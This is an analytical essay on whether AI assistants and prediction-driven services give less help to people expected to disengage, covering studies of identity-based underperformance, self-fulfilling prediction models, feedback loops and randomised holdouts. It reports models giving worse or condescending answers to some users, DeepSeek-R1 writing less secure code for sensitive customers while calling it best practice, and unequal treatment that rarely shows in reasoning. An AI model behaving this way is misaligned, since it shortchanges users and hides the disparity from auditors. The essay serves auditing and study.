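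More reasoning is more effort, but the reason for the difference is unclear. The model might be working harder for people it considers important, or it might think longer because it suspects that a safety researcher is testing it. Withholding help on a borderline request may reflect distrust rather than an attempt to save effort. The comparison also shows only that some people get more reasoning than an ordinary user, not that anyone gets less because they seem likely to ignore the answer.

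For an auditor, the most important finding is that the models rarely mentioned the user in their reasoning. In the main Claude experiment, Zhong and colleagues found an explicit mention of who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Someone who read the reasoning to check for unequal treatment would usually find no sign of it. Only summaries of the Sonnet models' reasoning were available, so some mentions may have been lost. The researchers extended part of the study to 24 models from several companies, but only for two tasks, predicting their own behaviour and grading answers. In a full repeat with GLM-5.2, differences in suspicion between individual users were no longer significant. The results on reasoning and help are therefore mainly about Claude.

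Older experiments looked at groups who might expect worse service. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography of the user before each of 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, and also ran each model without a biography for comparison.

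On the questions about misconceptions, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers of English. On the science questions, Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when it had no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Claude declined one question because it seemed to lie outside the person's experience of life in a small village, but answered it correctly for other users.

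That reply is the closest thing to effort rationing in this study, because the model withheld help based on a guess about what the person could do with it. But the guess was about whether he would understand, not whether he would follow advice or come back. The model also refused openly, whereas nothing in the wrong answers showed that other users were getting better ones.

The work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026, but it tested models from 2024, so the results describe older systems. The user biographies were also crude, which the researchers acknowledge may have exaggerated the effect. Later work suggests that the general problem continued after those models. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that signs of identity in a person's writing biased answers in five high-stakes uses,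 including medical advice. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B with 18 stated identities and found that its accuracy on the same question changed with the identity. The model still had the underlying knowledge when the prompt included an identity, so ignorance did not cause the worse answers. Neither study covers the models that most people use in late 2026.

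All of these results depend on how the experimenter signals who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six common cues to a user's identity across seven models and four writing and advice tasks. The cues mostly shifted responses in similar directions, but they differed enough to change a study's conclusions about bias. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) argues that such tests may not measure what they are supposed to. It examines whether different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in the same way, and whether one type of cue produces distinguishable responses for different groups.

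An experiment on disengagement would face the same difficulty. A churn score, a run of unanswered messages, a curt tone or a line in the assistant's notes can each make a user look likely to leave. A model might respond to one of these signals and ignore the rest, so if a test used only a curt tone and found no effect, the other signals might still have one.

### Code written for different people

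Programs are useful for this kind of experiment because a computer can run them to check whether they work. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,055 programming problems. Each problem was given once with no information about the user and 18 times with a short description of the developer who needed help, one for each combination of three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. None of the descriptions suggested that the developer would ignore or abandon the code.

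Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.58% of the problems when the prompt did not describe the user. It solved fewer with each of the 18 user descriptions, by an average of 1.54 percentage points. Only one difference was statistically significant after correction, a drop of 3.6 points for a junior, non-binary Indian developer. The evidence is weak, but the consistent direction suggests that descriptions slightly reduce performance. Any irrelevant sentence in the prompt might have the same effect.

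GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, solved more problems with a description of the person (41.20% on average) than without one (36.68%), and all 18 improvements were significant. But its reasoning often ran past the token limit before it finished an answer, on 275 problems without a description and about 203 with one. The reported percentages are shares of all 1,055 problems, so an unfinished answer evidently counted as a failure. The difference of about 72 unfinished answers equals almost seven percentage points, which is more than the whole improvement. Most of the unfinished problems were hard ones that the model might have failed anyway, so the token limit may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is poor evidence that the model worked harder for a person it knew something about.

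The same study found a larger effect on how easy the code was to maintain, measured by an index that combines a program's length and complexity. Gemini's code for junior developers scored about 5 to 10 points below its average of 75.6 when no developer was described. For senior developers, the drop was about 2 to 4 points. By the paper's classification, the effects on maintainability are medium to large for every junior developer, although the abstract calls them negligible. GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference.

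Gemini may have scored lower on this index because it wrote longer programs with more explanation for beginners, which would be tailoring rather than less work. Gupta and colleagues also warn that text in the user's native language could lengthen a program and lower its score. Consistent with this, scores dropped more for Brazilian and Spanish developers than for Indian ones. Telling tailoring from carelessness would require checking whether the longer programs were easier for a beginner to follow.

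*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) found no statistically significant difference in security between programs that models wrote from generic prompts and from sector-specific ones. The researchers asked for the same kinds of program for eight sectors, from banking to nuclear power, and ran two automatic scanners on the results. The scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from generic prompts and 11.4% of those from sector prompts (p = 0.24, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time). No single sector differed significantly from the generic prompts. The sector prompts also left out some technical details of the task. When the researchers kept those details and changed only the terminology, the scanners flagged 13.2% of the programs.

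This null result is evidence against a large effect, but only weak evidence against a small one. With roughly 240 programs per sector, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more. The scanners also missed some faults. Two reviewers read 90 programs from the categories in which the scanners had flagged nothing and found 24 vulnerable. Because the experiment compared sectors rather than people, even a perfect null result would leave open whether models write worse code for a team that ignores their warnings.

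CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a case where the customer did seem to affect how secure the code was. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 50 coding tasks under 121 descriptions of the customer, and ran each combination five times. With no description, 19% of the programs had severe vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of Uyghurs and of the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

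The model wrote 250 programs for each description, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs where about 48 would have been normal. With 120 altered descriptions, a few gaps that large would appear by chance. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure because the descriptions CrowdStrike singles out involve subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Another language model judged the security of the code, and its judgments matched a human's for 91% of a sample of 85 programs. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such dangers.

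These findings do not contradict the null result from Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran. Their experiment used politically neutral sectors, and an 8.2-point gap like the one for Tibet would have been slightly too small for it to detect reliably.

CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's positions, which led the model to associate certain groups with negative traits. This association may then have affected work unrelated to politics. A model could in principle also come to associate negative traits with people whom others describe as unreliable, but this experiment did not test that.

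DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after producing a detailed plan in its reasoning. For a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote a payment program that exposed secret values in the code and contained invalid syntax, but described the program as following "PayPal's best practices".

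## Checking whether the prediction causes the disengagement

The experiments on language models measure what a model does for a person, but not what the person does next. If the clinic's assistant writes less often to a patient it expects to go silent, and he does go silent, his record looks the same whether he left because he got fewer messages or was about to leave anyway.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) lists four conditions for a prediction to fulfil itself. People must find it credible, they must act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to what they do, and the predicted outcome must then occur. In the paper's main example, tests of a coma patient's brain activity predict a poor outcome, doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, and the patient dies. The prediction comes true whether or not the patient would have recovered with more treatment.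 Mertens calls such a prophecy transformative if it changed the outcome, and operative if it changed only how the outcome came about. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, and because the prediction comes true in both cases, doctors see no error that could alert them to a mistake.

A clinic that cuts follow-up for patients with low scores has already trusted the scores and acted on them. It still has to find out whether follow-up affects who stays. If follow-up has no effect, the prediction is accurate but the cut doesn't cause anyone to leave.

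### Harmful models and self-fulfilling models

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a prediction model can do harm while still looking accurate. The paper is about medical prognosis, but its mathematics applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether a person stays. In the clinic's case, Y = 1 means that the patient stays, and the treatment is follow-up. The model gives each patient a score f(x), the predicted chance of staying for someone with feature x. The clinic follows up only patients whose score is above a threshold λ.

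A model is harmful to a group if fewer of its members have the good outcome under the new policy than under the old one:

p_new(Y = 1 | x) < p_old(Y = 1 | x)

A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if it ranks people at least as well after the clinic starts using it as before:

AUC_new ≥ AUC_old

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots a model's hits against its false alarms. AUC is also the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who stayed than to a randomly chosen person who left, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a model that ranks every pair correctly gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that predicts 70% and 50% for two groups has the same AUC as one that predicts 90% and 10% for the same two groups.

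Unlike the everyday meaning of "self-fulfilling", this definition does not require the prediction to cause anything, so a model that changed nobody's outcome would satisfy it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues chose it because developers commonly use AUC to check whether a model still works after deployment. A harmful model that is self-fulfilling will pass that check.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' two main results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that either everyone or no one received the treatment before, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of people stays the same. Under Proposition 5, the model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment doesn't lower the chance of Y = 1 in either group, and never self-fulfilling if the treatment lowers that chance in both. Proposition 8 in their 2023 preprint (Proposition 7 in the journal version)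 covers harm. When Y = 1 is the good outcome, a model harms a group if and only if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or introduces one that hurts them.

Taking helpful follow-up away from the people with the lowest scores meets the conditions of both propositions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. Without it they die even sooner, and the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours better than before.

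Neither proposition refers to the model's accuracy on past data. A developer can test a model thoroughly on old records without learning whether the policy built on it will do harm.

### An example with 200 patients

Suppose the clinic has 200 patients (all numbers here are invented). The 100 in group A replied to the assistant's first message and the 100 in group B did not. With follow-up, 70% of group A and 50% of group B stay. Without it, 65% of group A and 25% of group B stay. The clinic has been following up with everyone, so its model learns to predict 70% for group A and 50% for group B. To save effort, the clinic stops following up with patients whose predicted chance of staying is below 60%, which ends follow-up for all of group B.

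Before the cut, 120 people stay and 80 leave, which makes 9,600 pairs of one person who stays and one who leaves. In 3,500 of these pairs, the person who stays is from group A and the one who leaves is from group B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 1,500 pairs the groups are reversed, so the model ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 4,600, both people are from the same group and so have the same score, and each pair counts as half. The AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60.

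After the cut, only 25 people in group B stay, and the total number who stay falls from 120 to 95. There are now 9,975 pairs, of which the model ranks 5,250 correctly, 750 wrongly and 3,975 as ties. The AUC is now 0.73, a clear improvement, even though the clinic has lost 25 patients it would have kept.

Seventy-five people in group B left, as their low scores suggested they might. If follow-up never drives anyone away, 50 of them would have left anyway and 25 left because of the cut. In Mertens's terms, the prophecy was operative for the 50 and transformative for the 25. We can't tell from the records which people left because of the cut.

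The clinic could have changed its policy in other ways, and comparing them shows what AUC responds to.

| Follow-up before | Follow-up after | People who stay | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Group A only | 120 → 95 | 0.60 → 0.73 |
| Everyone | Group B only | 120 → 115 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| No one | Group A only | 90 → 95 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| No one | Group B only | 90 → 115 | 0.70 → 0.58 |

AUC measures the gap between the groups, so it rises whenever group A gets the follow-up and falls whenever group B does, whether the clinic gains or loses patients. The last row is the most useful of the four changes, since it keeps 25 more patients, but it produces the largest fall in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a team relying on performance figures might withdraw a policy that was helping people. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*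 (2026) similarly finds that when a provider uses predictions to decide whom to contact, picking the model with the best AUC does not generally give the most effective outreach.

Someone who knows the old policy can still learn from a change in AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a table for working out afterwards whether a deployment did harm, based on three facts: whether Y = 1 is the good outcome, whether everyone or no one received the treatment before, and whether AUC rose or fell. Only one group's treatment has changed, so only that group's outcomes can have changed. If everyone had follow-up before and only high scorers have it now, the low scorers' treatment has changed. A rise in AUC means that the gap between the groups widened, so the low scorers must be doing worse, and the deployment was harmful. If no one had follow-up before, the high scorers' treatment has changed, and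 the same rise means that they are doing better.

An auditor can easily pick the wrong row of that table when the model is a churn score, which predicts leaving. The rows for a bad outcome assume that people with high scores receive the treatment, as when doctors give cholesterol drugs to patients at high risk of a heart attack. A system that rations effort instead gives less to people with a high risk of leaving. The auditor should therefore first convert the churn score into a predicted chance of staying, which leaves the AUC unchanged, and then read the rows for a good outcome.

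Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for checking after the fact whether a model that went into use without a proper trial may have done harm. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models. It also rests on strict assumptions that most real systems do not meet, because they use many features, set effort by degrees and replace a policy that already varied from person to person. In simulations within the same simple set-up, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised AUC by more than 0.1, about as much as in the clinic's case.

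### Why retraining hides the damage

Checking calibration, which is also common, does catch the problem in this example, at least at first. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match what happens, so that half of the people it gives a 50% chance of staying do stay. The model predicted that 50% of group B would stay, but after the cut only 25% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. They add that medical researchers check calibration much less often than AUC.

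A loss of calibration shows that something changed, but a team may misread it. Teams usually respond to a miscalibrated model by retraining it on recent data. The retrained model predicts 25% for group B, which is correct for people who get no follow-up. It will stay calibrated as long as the policy stays the same, so checking calibration will no longer reveal the problem, even though patients are still leaving.

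The new estimate also makes the cut harder to reverse. Suppose the clinic later hires another nurse and lowers its threshold from 60% to 40%. Group B would have returned to the list under the original model's estimate of 50%, but the retrained model's estimate of 25% keeps them off it. If the clinic instead allocated effort by the square-root rule, halving the estimate would cut the optimal effort to a quarter.

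The clinic also would not notice if its follow-up became more effective. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs have failed. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%, which excludes patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. The technology later improves enough that it might save some of these patients, but none of them receive it, so the improvement never appears in the hospital's data. Similarly, the clinic might write much better reminders next year and have no record of how group B would have responded.

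One suggested remedy is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes this for systems that judge whether further treatment is pointless, and notes that it leaves less data to learn from. The remedy works only if some people were treated despite a poor prediction. Once the clinic has ended follow-up for everyone in group B, it has no such cases to learn from.

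### A slower loop through the data

A service can also lose a group gradually without predicting anything about particular people. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied systems that developers repeatedly retrain on data from their current users. Standard training minimises the average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. Its members get more errors, more of them leave, and developers train the next version on even less data about them.

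In their model, the expected number of users from a group in the next round is

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

and the share who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. In the simplest version, the share who leave equals the error rate. The group's size then settles at the number of newcomers divided by the error rate. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group whose requests go wrong 20% of the time settles at 5,000 users, one with 5% errors at 20,000, and one with 50% errors at 2,000.

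Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two clusters of data points, representing two groups of users. The model draws a straight line to separate two classes of points. One line works well for both clusters, but each cluster also has its own best line, which does no better than chance on the other. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 newcomers per round, and at first the model serves both about equally well. Then random differences in accuracy leave slightly fewer users in the right cluster. Training tilts the line towards the left cluster, more users on the right leave, and the line tilts further. After 500 rounds, they report, there are nearly no samples from the right cluster, and its users get high error rates. Their equation still adds 1,000 newcomers to that group every round, so the group must have shrunk to a small share of the data rather than to nothing.

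In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy dropped sharply only after about 300 rounds. An auditor checking the system in the first hundred rounds could have found two groups of similar size receiving similar service and concluded that the system was fair.

Hashimoto and colleagues give a smaller example that makes it easier to see why a tiny difference grows. Half the users want the answer 1 and half want −1. The system gives everyone the average of what its users want, and each user's error is the squared distance between that answer and the one they wanted. The answer is therefore 0, and both groups have an error of 1. If 51% of users want 1 instead, the answer moves to 0.02, the larger group's error falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04. Under the example's rule for leaving, 38% of the larger group and 35% of the smaller group stay. Even after equal numbers of newcomers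 join both groups, the larger group makes up 51.1% of users in the next round, and its lead keeps growing.

Hashimoto and colleagues also collected data from people, using ten versions of a text autocomplete system built from different mixes of tweets in African-American English and standard American English. A thousand paid online workers each copied out ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one version, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into their equations and simulated many rounds. They estimated that about 70% of users in the African-American English group would stay with ordinary training, compared with 85% under a training method that protects the worst-served group. However, the workers only reported whether they would keep using the system, so the study did not observe anyone actually leaving.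 The workers were also assigned a dialect whether or not they spoke it.

This loop is not effort rationing, because the system does not aim to save effort or predict who will leave. But the two could reinforce each other. If a clinic cuts follow-up for quiet patients and many of them leave, its next assistant will learn mostly from talkative ones. It will then be less effective with quiet patients, so full follow-up will help them less than before.

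*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares policies on the populations each one produces. Every policy was a reasonable compromise between fairness and the decision-maker's own losses before deployment, but some turned out worse than another policy in both respects afterwards. A fairer policy can therefore also be better for the organisation that uses it, which a comparison on the original population would not reveal.

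### Evidence that such effects are often small

All of the harm in these examples depends on how strongly we assume people react to worse service. Many predictions are accurate without causing the outcome they predict. If half of group B had stayed with or without follow-up, the clinic's cut to follow-up would not have changed the AUC or the number of patients.

The longest research record on this question comes from schools, though it concerns teachers' predictions and pupils' achievement rather than disengagement. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* describes a 1965 experiment in which Rosenthal, a psychologist, and Jacobson, a school principal, told teachers at a Californian elementary school that a test had identified children who were about to make a spurt in intellectual growth. Rosenthal and Jacobson had chosen these children at random. After a year, the 65 "spurters" had gained an average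 of 12.2 IQ points, and the other 255 children had gained 8.4.

The difference came almost entirely from the first two grades, where only 19 children were labelled. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, points out that five of the labelled children had scores that are hard to believe, including a rise from 17 to 110, and that the difference disappears without them. Rosenthal and Jacobson report that a repeat of the experiment in two Midwestern schools found no effect on total IQ. About a third of the later attempts to demonstrate such effects succeeded, which is too few for a strong and general effect but more than the one in twenty expected by chance.

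*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments in which researchers misled teachers about their pupils. The average effect on IQ was 0.11 standard deviations, less than two points. The effect was larger when teachers had spent less time with their pupils beforehand. Teachers who already knew a child seem to have trusted their own impression over what the researchers told them.

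Outside experiments, teachers form their own expectations, and these are mostly accurate. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement, and that the rest is self-fulfilling. The clinic is only a rough analogy, but the same proportions there would mean a much smaller harm. With full follow-up, groups A and B are 20 percentage points apart. If that difference made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the gap after the cut, group B would fall from 50% to between 40% and 43%, not to 25%, and the clinic would lose seven to ten patients instead of 25.

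Jussim and Harber's review, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005), concludes that the effects of teachers' expectations are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up over time. Hill and Jones (2021) found the same with better data in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*. They used North Carolina records in which teachers had rated every pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale before seeing the test results. Some teachers consistently give higher ratings than others, so the researchers could compare how the same child did under more and less optimistic teachers. An expectation one level higher raised test scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, and the gain generally did not last into later years.

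*The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports much larger effects. It cites an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations across nine meta-analyses. It also reports differences of 0.85 to 0.92 between types of teacher, for example between those who expect large progress from a whole class and those who expect little. However, the teachers who expected more also explained concepts better, gave more useful feedback and spent more time teaching, so comparing them with other teachers measures the effect of good teaching as well as of high expectations. The experiments and the North Carolina study are better evidence of what happens when only the expectation changes, and they point to small effects.

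Teachers' expectations have small average effects in schools, which is some reason to doubt that a prediction of disengagement will usually drive people away. Another is Jussim's conclusion that high expectations help pupils more than low ones harm them, since a system that rations effort is acting on low expectations. But the same research describes conditions that strengthen the effects, and several fit an AI system. Self-fulfilling prophecies are stronger among teachers who do not revise their views, and a score that nobody updates, or a note saying "patient disengaged", is at least as rigid. They are also stronger when people have just entered an unfamiliar situation, as new patients have. Some of the largest recorded effects are on African-American pupils, pupils from lower social classes and pupils with a history of low achievement. Diagnostic labels often have strong effects too, apparently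 because they carry scientific authority.

Hill and Jones also found one exception to the fading. When a pupil had the same teacher two years in a row, a high expectation in the first year had an even larger effect on scores in the second. Most pupils get a new teacher each year, who forms a fresh opinion, but a patient may keep the same assistant, with the same notes, for as long as he stays with the clinic. An assistant can also stop writing to a patient altogether, whereas a teacher who expects little of a pupil still teaches him with the rest of the class.

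### A random holdout

A clinic can use a random holdout to measure the effect of its own predictions, which it can't infer from the formal results or the classroom studies. From the patients it would normally stop following up because the model expects them to disengage, it picks some at random and follows them up anyway. Because chance alone decides who gets the follow-up, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the follow-up. If 50% of the holdout stay and 25% of the others do, cutting follow-up is causing disengagement. If about 25% stay in both groups, the model was right about these patients and more messages would not have kept them.

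The holdout also provides the data that the clinic lost when it ended follow-up. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) describes the reverse problem in services that routinely help everyone. A model's forecast of what would happen without help is hard to check there, but the untreated control group of a randomised trial allows a fair test. The clinic instead lacks a treated group, and a permanent holdout supplies one each time the team retrains the model.

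How many people the clinic needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (significance) and an 80% chance of finding a real one (power). Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares who stay in the two groups and p̄ for their average. The number of people in each group is then

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

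where 1.96 and 0.8416 come from the chosen significance and power.

| Stay with follow-up | Stay without | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
| 50% | 40% | 388 |
| 50% | 45% | 1,565 |

The difference is squared in the denominator, so an effect one-fifth as large requires about 27 times as many people. The middle row matches the upper end of the rough estimate from the classroom research. A clinic that expects a large effect and tests 58 people per group would have only about an 8% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, so a null result would rule out very little.

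These figures assume two groups of equal size. If the clinic already withholds follow-up from thousands of people, it can compare the holdout with all of them, so the holdout can be about half as large. The clinic should draw the holdout from people with low scores. If it draws from all patients and only half have low scores, it will need to follow up with twice as many to learn the same thing.

Randomising individual patients can be the wrong design if nurses see the model's scores and adjust their efforts. A nurse who believes that a patient is about to leave may treat him accordingly even if he is in the holdout. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test of whether deploying a model is safe. Researchers randomly choose which carers can see the model's predictions, then compare the average outcomes of the two groups of patients. This measures the effect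 of the whole deployment, including anything the carers do differently. It also requires more patients, because those with the same nurse tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per nurse and a correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes, the trial needs nearly twice as many patients as one that randomises them individually.

A holdout can also mislead if its members don't get full effort. If the clinic rations effort by a written rule, it can switch that rule off for the holdout. But a language model that has learned to ration effort by itself may do less for unresponsive patients in both groups, based on their silence or its own notes about them. The outcomes will then match, and the clinic will conclude that effort makes no difference. To prevent this, the clinic can remove scores and judgments about engagement from what the model reads about holdout patients. It should also record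 the searches, checks and messages in both groups to confirm that the holdout got more of them.

The clinic must also count everyone in the group to which the lottery assigned them, including patients who never open a message, because they are the people the test is about. The assistant should not judge who has disengaged. Jussim notes that teachers' expectations predict grades more accurately than they predict standardised test scores, probably because expectations also bias the teachers' grading. An assistant that predicts silence might similarly record a late or brief reply as disengagement. Pharmacy refills and attended appointments are safer measures, because the assistant has no part in recording them.

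A clinic with a few hundred patients can find out in this way whether ending follow-up halves the number who stay. To detect a loss of five patients in every hundred, it would have to pool its results with other clinics.

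## Deciding who gets more help when capacity is short

Suppose the clinic has learned from a random holdout that follow-up keeps patients, but its nurses have time to follow up with only 100 of the 200. If the clinic picks the patients most likely to stay, it follows up with group A and keeps 95 of the 200. If it picks the patients follow-up would help most, it follows up with group B and keeps 115.

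Nurses have limited time, so a call to one patient leaves less time for others. A second check of a dose by an AI assistant costs money, but it takes nothing away from the next patient unless the developer has fixed a total computing budget. An argument that justifies rationing nurses' calls may therefore not justify skipping the check.

### Ranking by outcome or by benefit

Write p₀ for a patient's chance of staying without follow-up and p₁ for the chance with it. The number of patients the clinic can expect to keep is

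(sum of p₀ over everyone) + (sum of p₁ − p₀ over those it follows up)

The first sum is the same no matter who gets the help, so the clinic keeps the most patients by serving those with the largest p₁ − p₀. A high p₁ alone is no reason to serve someone, because p₀ may be almost as high.

Whether a ranking by predicted outcome gives the same answer depends on how the help works.

| Effect of the help | Benefit, p₁ − p₀ | Whom to serve first |
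|---|---|---|
| Multiplies everyone's chance of staying by m | (m − 1)·p₀ | Those most likely to stay |
| Prevents a fixed share r of departures | r·(1 − p₀) | Those most likely to leave |
| Adds the same amount for everyone | Constant | Makes no difference |

The first row is the only one in which favouring the people likely to stay does more good. It applies to help that is useless without the person's cooperation, such as a training plan that only some people will follow. The clinic's case is closer to the second row, because follow-up prevents a seventh of the departures in group A and a third of those in group B.

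Reversing the list, so that the patients most likely to leave get help first, is not a safe rule either. Suppose the clinic also had 100 patients who had changed their phone numbers, and 5% of them stayed with or without follow-up. They would go to the top of the list, and the nurses would spend all their time on calls that reach nobody.

Benefit is harder to estimate than outcome because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without follow-up. Comparing groups, as in a random holdout, gives a less precise estimate. If half of 100 similar patients stay, the standard error of that share (the typical size of a chance error) is 5 percentage points. If the clinic follows up 50 of them and compares the two halves, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. Reducing it to 5 would take 400 patients, and the difference is usually much smaller than the share itself. But the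 clinic only needs to rank patients roughly by benefit, and a rough estimate of benefit can do that better than a precise estimate of outcome.

### Calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to expectant and new mothers, most of them very poor. About 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a small share of the mothers each week to encourage them to keep listening. This case directly concerns predicted disengagement, but a scheduling program chose whom to call, and the effort was a person's phone call rather than a language model's work.

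Researchers working with ARMMAN first tried to predict which women would stop listening. *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) notes that such models often flag more people than an organisation can reach. They also don't predict whom a call would help. The researchers therefore turned to restless bandits, a method for choosing which few people to contact each week. The bandits are called "restless" because people's behaviour changes whether or not anyone contacts them.

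Each week, the program classes a mother as engaging if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaging otherwise. It estimates her chance of engaging next week, with and without a call, and ranks mothers by the Whittle index. If the planner were paid to leave a mother alone this week, her index would be the smallest payment that made calling and not calling equally attractive. If a call would make no difference, her index is zero, however likely she is to listen or drop out.

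A simplified calculation shows why the program has to look further ahead than next week. If a mother is not listening now and no more calls follow, one call gains on average

extra weeks of listening = d / (1 − s + r)

where d is the rise in her chance of listening next week, s is the chance that a listener listens again the week after, and r is the chance that a non-listener resumes without a call. Take two mothers with d = 0.2 and s = 0.8. The first often comes back unprompted (r = 0.6), and a call to her gains a quarter of a week. The second rarely does (r = 0.1), and a call to her gains two-thirds of a week. The second mother looks like the worse prospect, but her call is worth more because the first would soon have returned anyway.

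In the first field trial, 48% of the mothers were like the second mother, with less than a 20% chance of resuming in any week without a call. The trial, reported in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), randomly divided 23,003 mothers into three groups for seven weeks. In one group, the program chose about 225 mothers a week for a call. In another, staff called the same number in order of enrolment. In the third, staff called only mothers who asked.

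Listening declined in all three groups. The researchers measured how far the number of listeners had fallen below its starting level each week, then added up these weekly drops. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. It was 32% lower when the program chose whom to call, which means about 89 more mothers, out of 7,668, were listening in an average week. It was only 5% lower when staff called in order of enrolment, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.74). The total was 28% lower with the program's choices than with calls in order of enrolment, but this result is less certain (p = 0.098).

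Among the non-listeners called in the first week of the trial, 31.2% of those chosen by the program were listening by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those called in order of enrolment. This difference is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because the program favoured mothers with a good chance of listening again after a call, and some of them might have come back without one, so only the comparison between whole groups measures benefit.

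The estimates of benefit behind these choices were crude. Few mothers in the earlier records had received a call, so Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls. They pooled the calls within each cluster to estimate a call's effect, and assigned new mothers to clusters using details such as age, income and education. This assumes that mothers who behave alike without a call also respond alike to one. A few clusters had too few calls for an estimate, so the researchers had to fill in a value.

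Two later tests went less well. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program did not prevent a significant number of lapses among 44,000 mothers in January 2022 or 15,000 in May. The May model predicted mothers' behaviour slightly better than the 2021 model. An accurate model can still lead to poor choices if its remaining errors affect the order of the few people at the top of the list.

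One response is to train the model directly on the decision about whom to call. The standard version learns to predict each mother's behaviour as accurately as possible, and a separate step turns the predictions into a ranking. The decision-focused version adjusts the same model to maximise the listening that its ranking would have produced, as estimated from past records. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with three groups of 3,000 mothers, two of which received 300 calls a week each. After six weeks of calls, the standard version had reduced lapses by 10% compared with no calls, and the decision-focused version by 31%.

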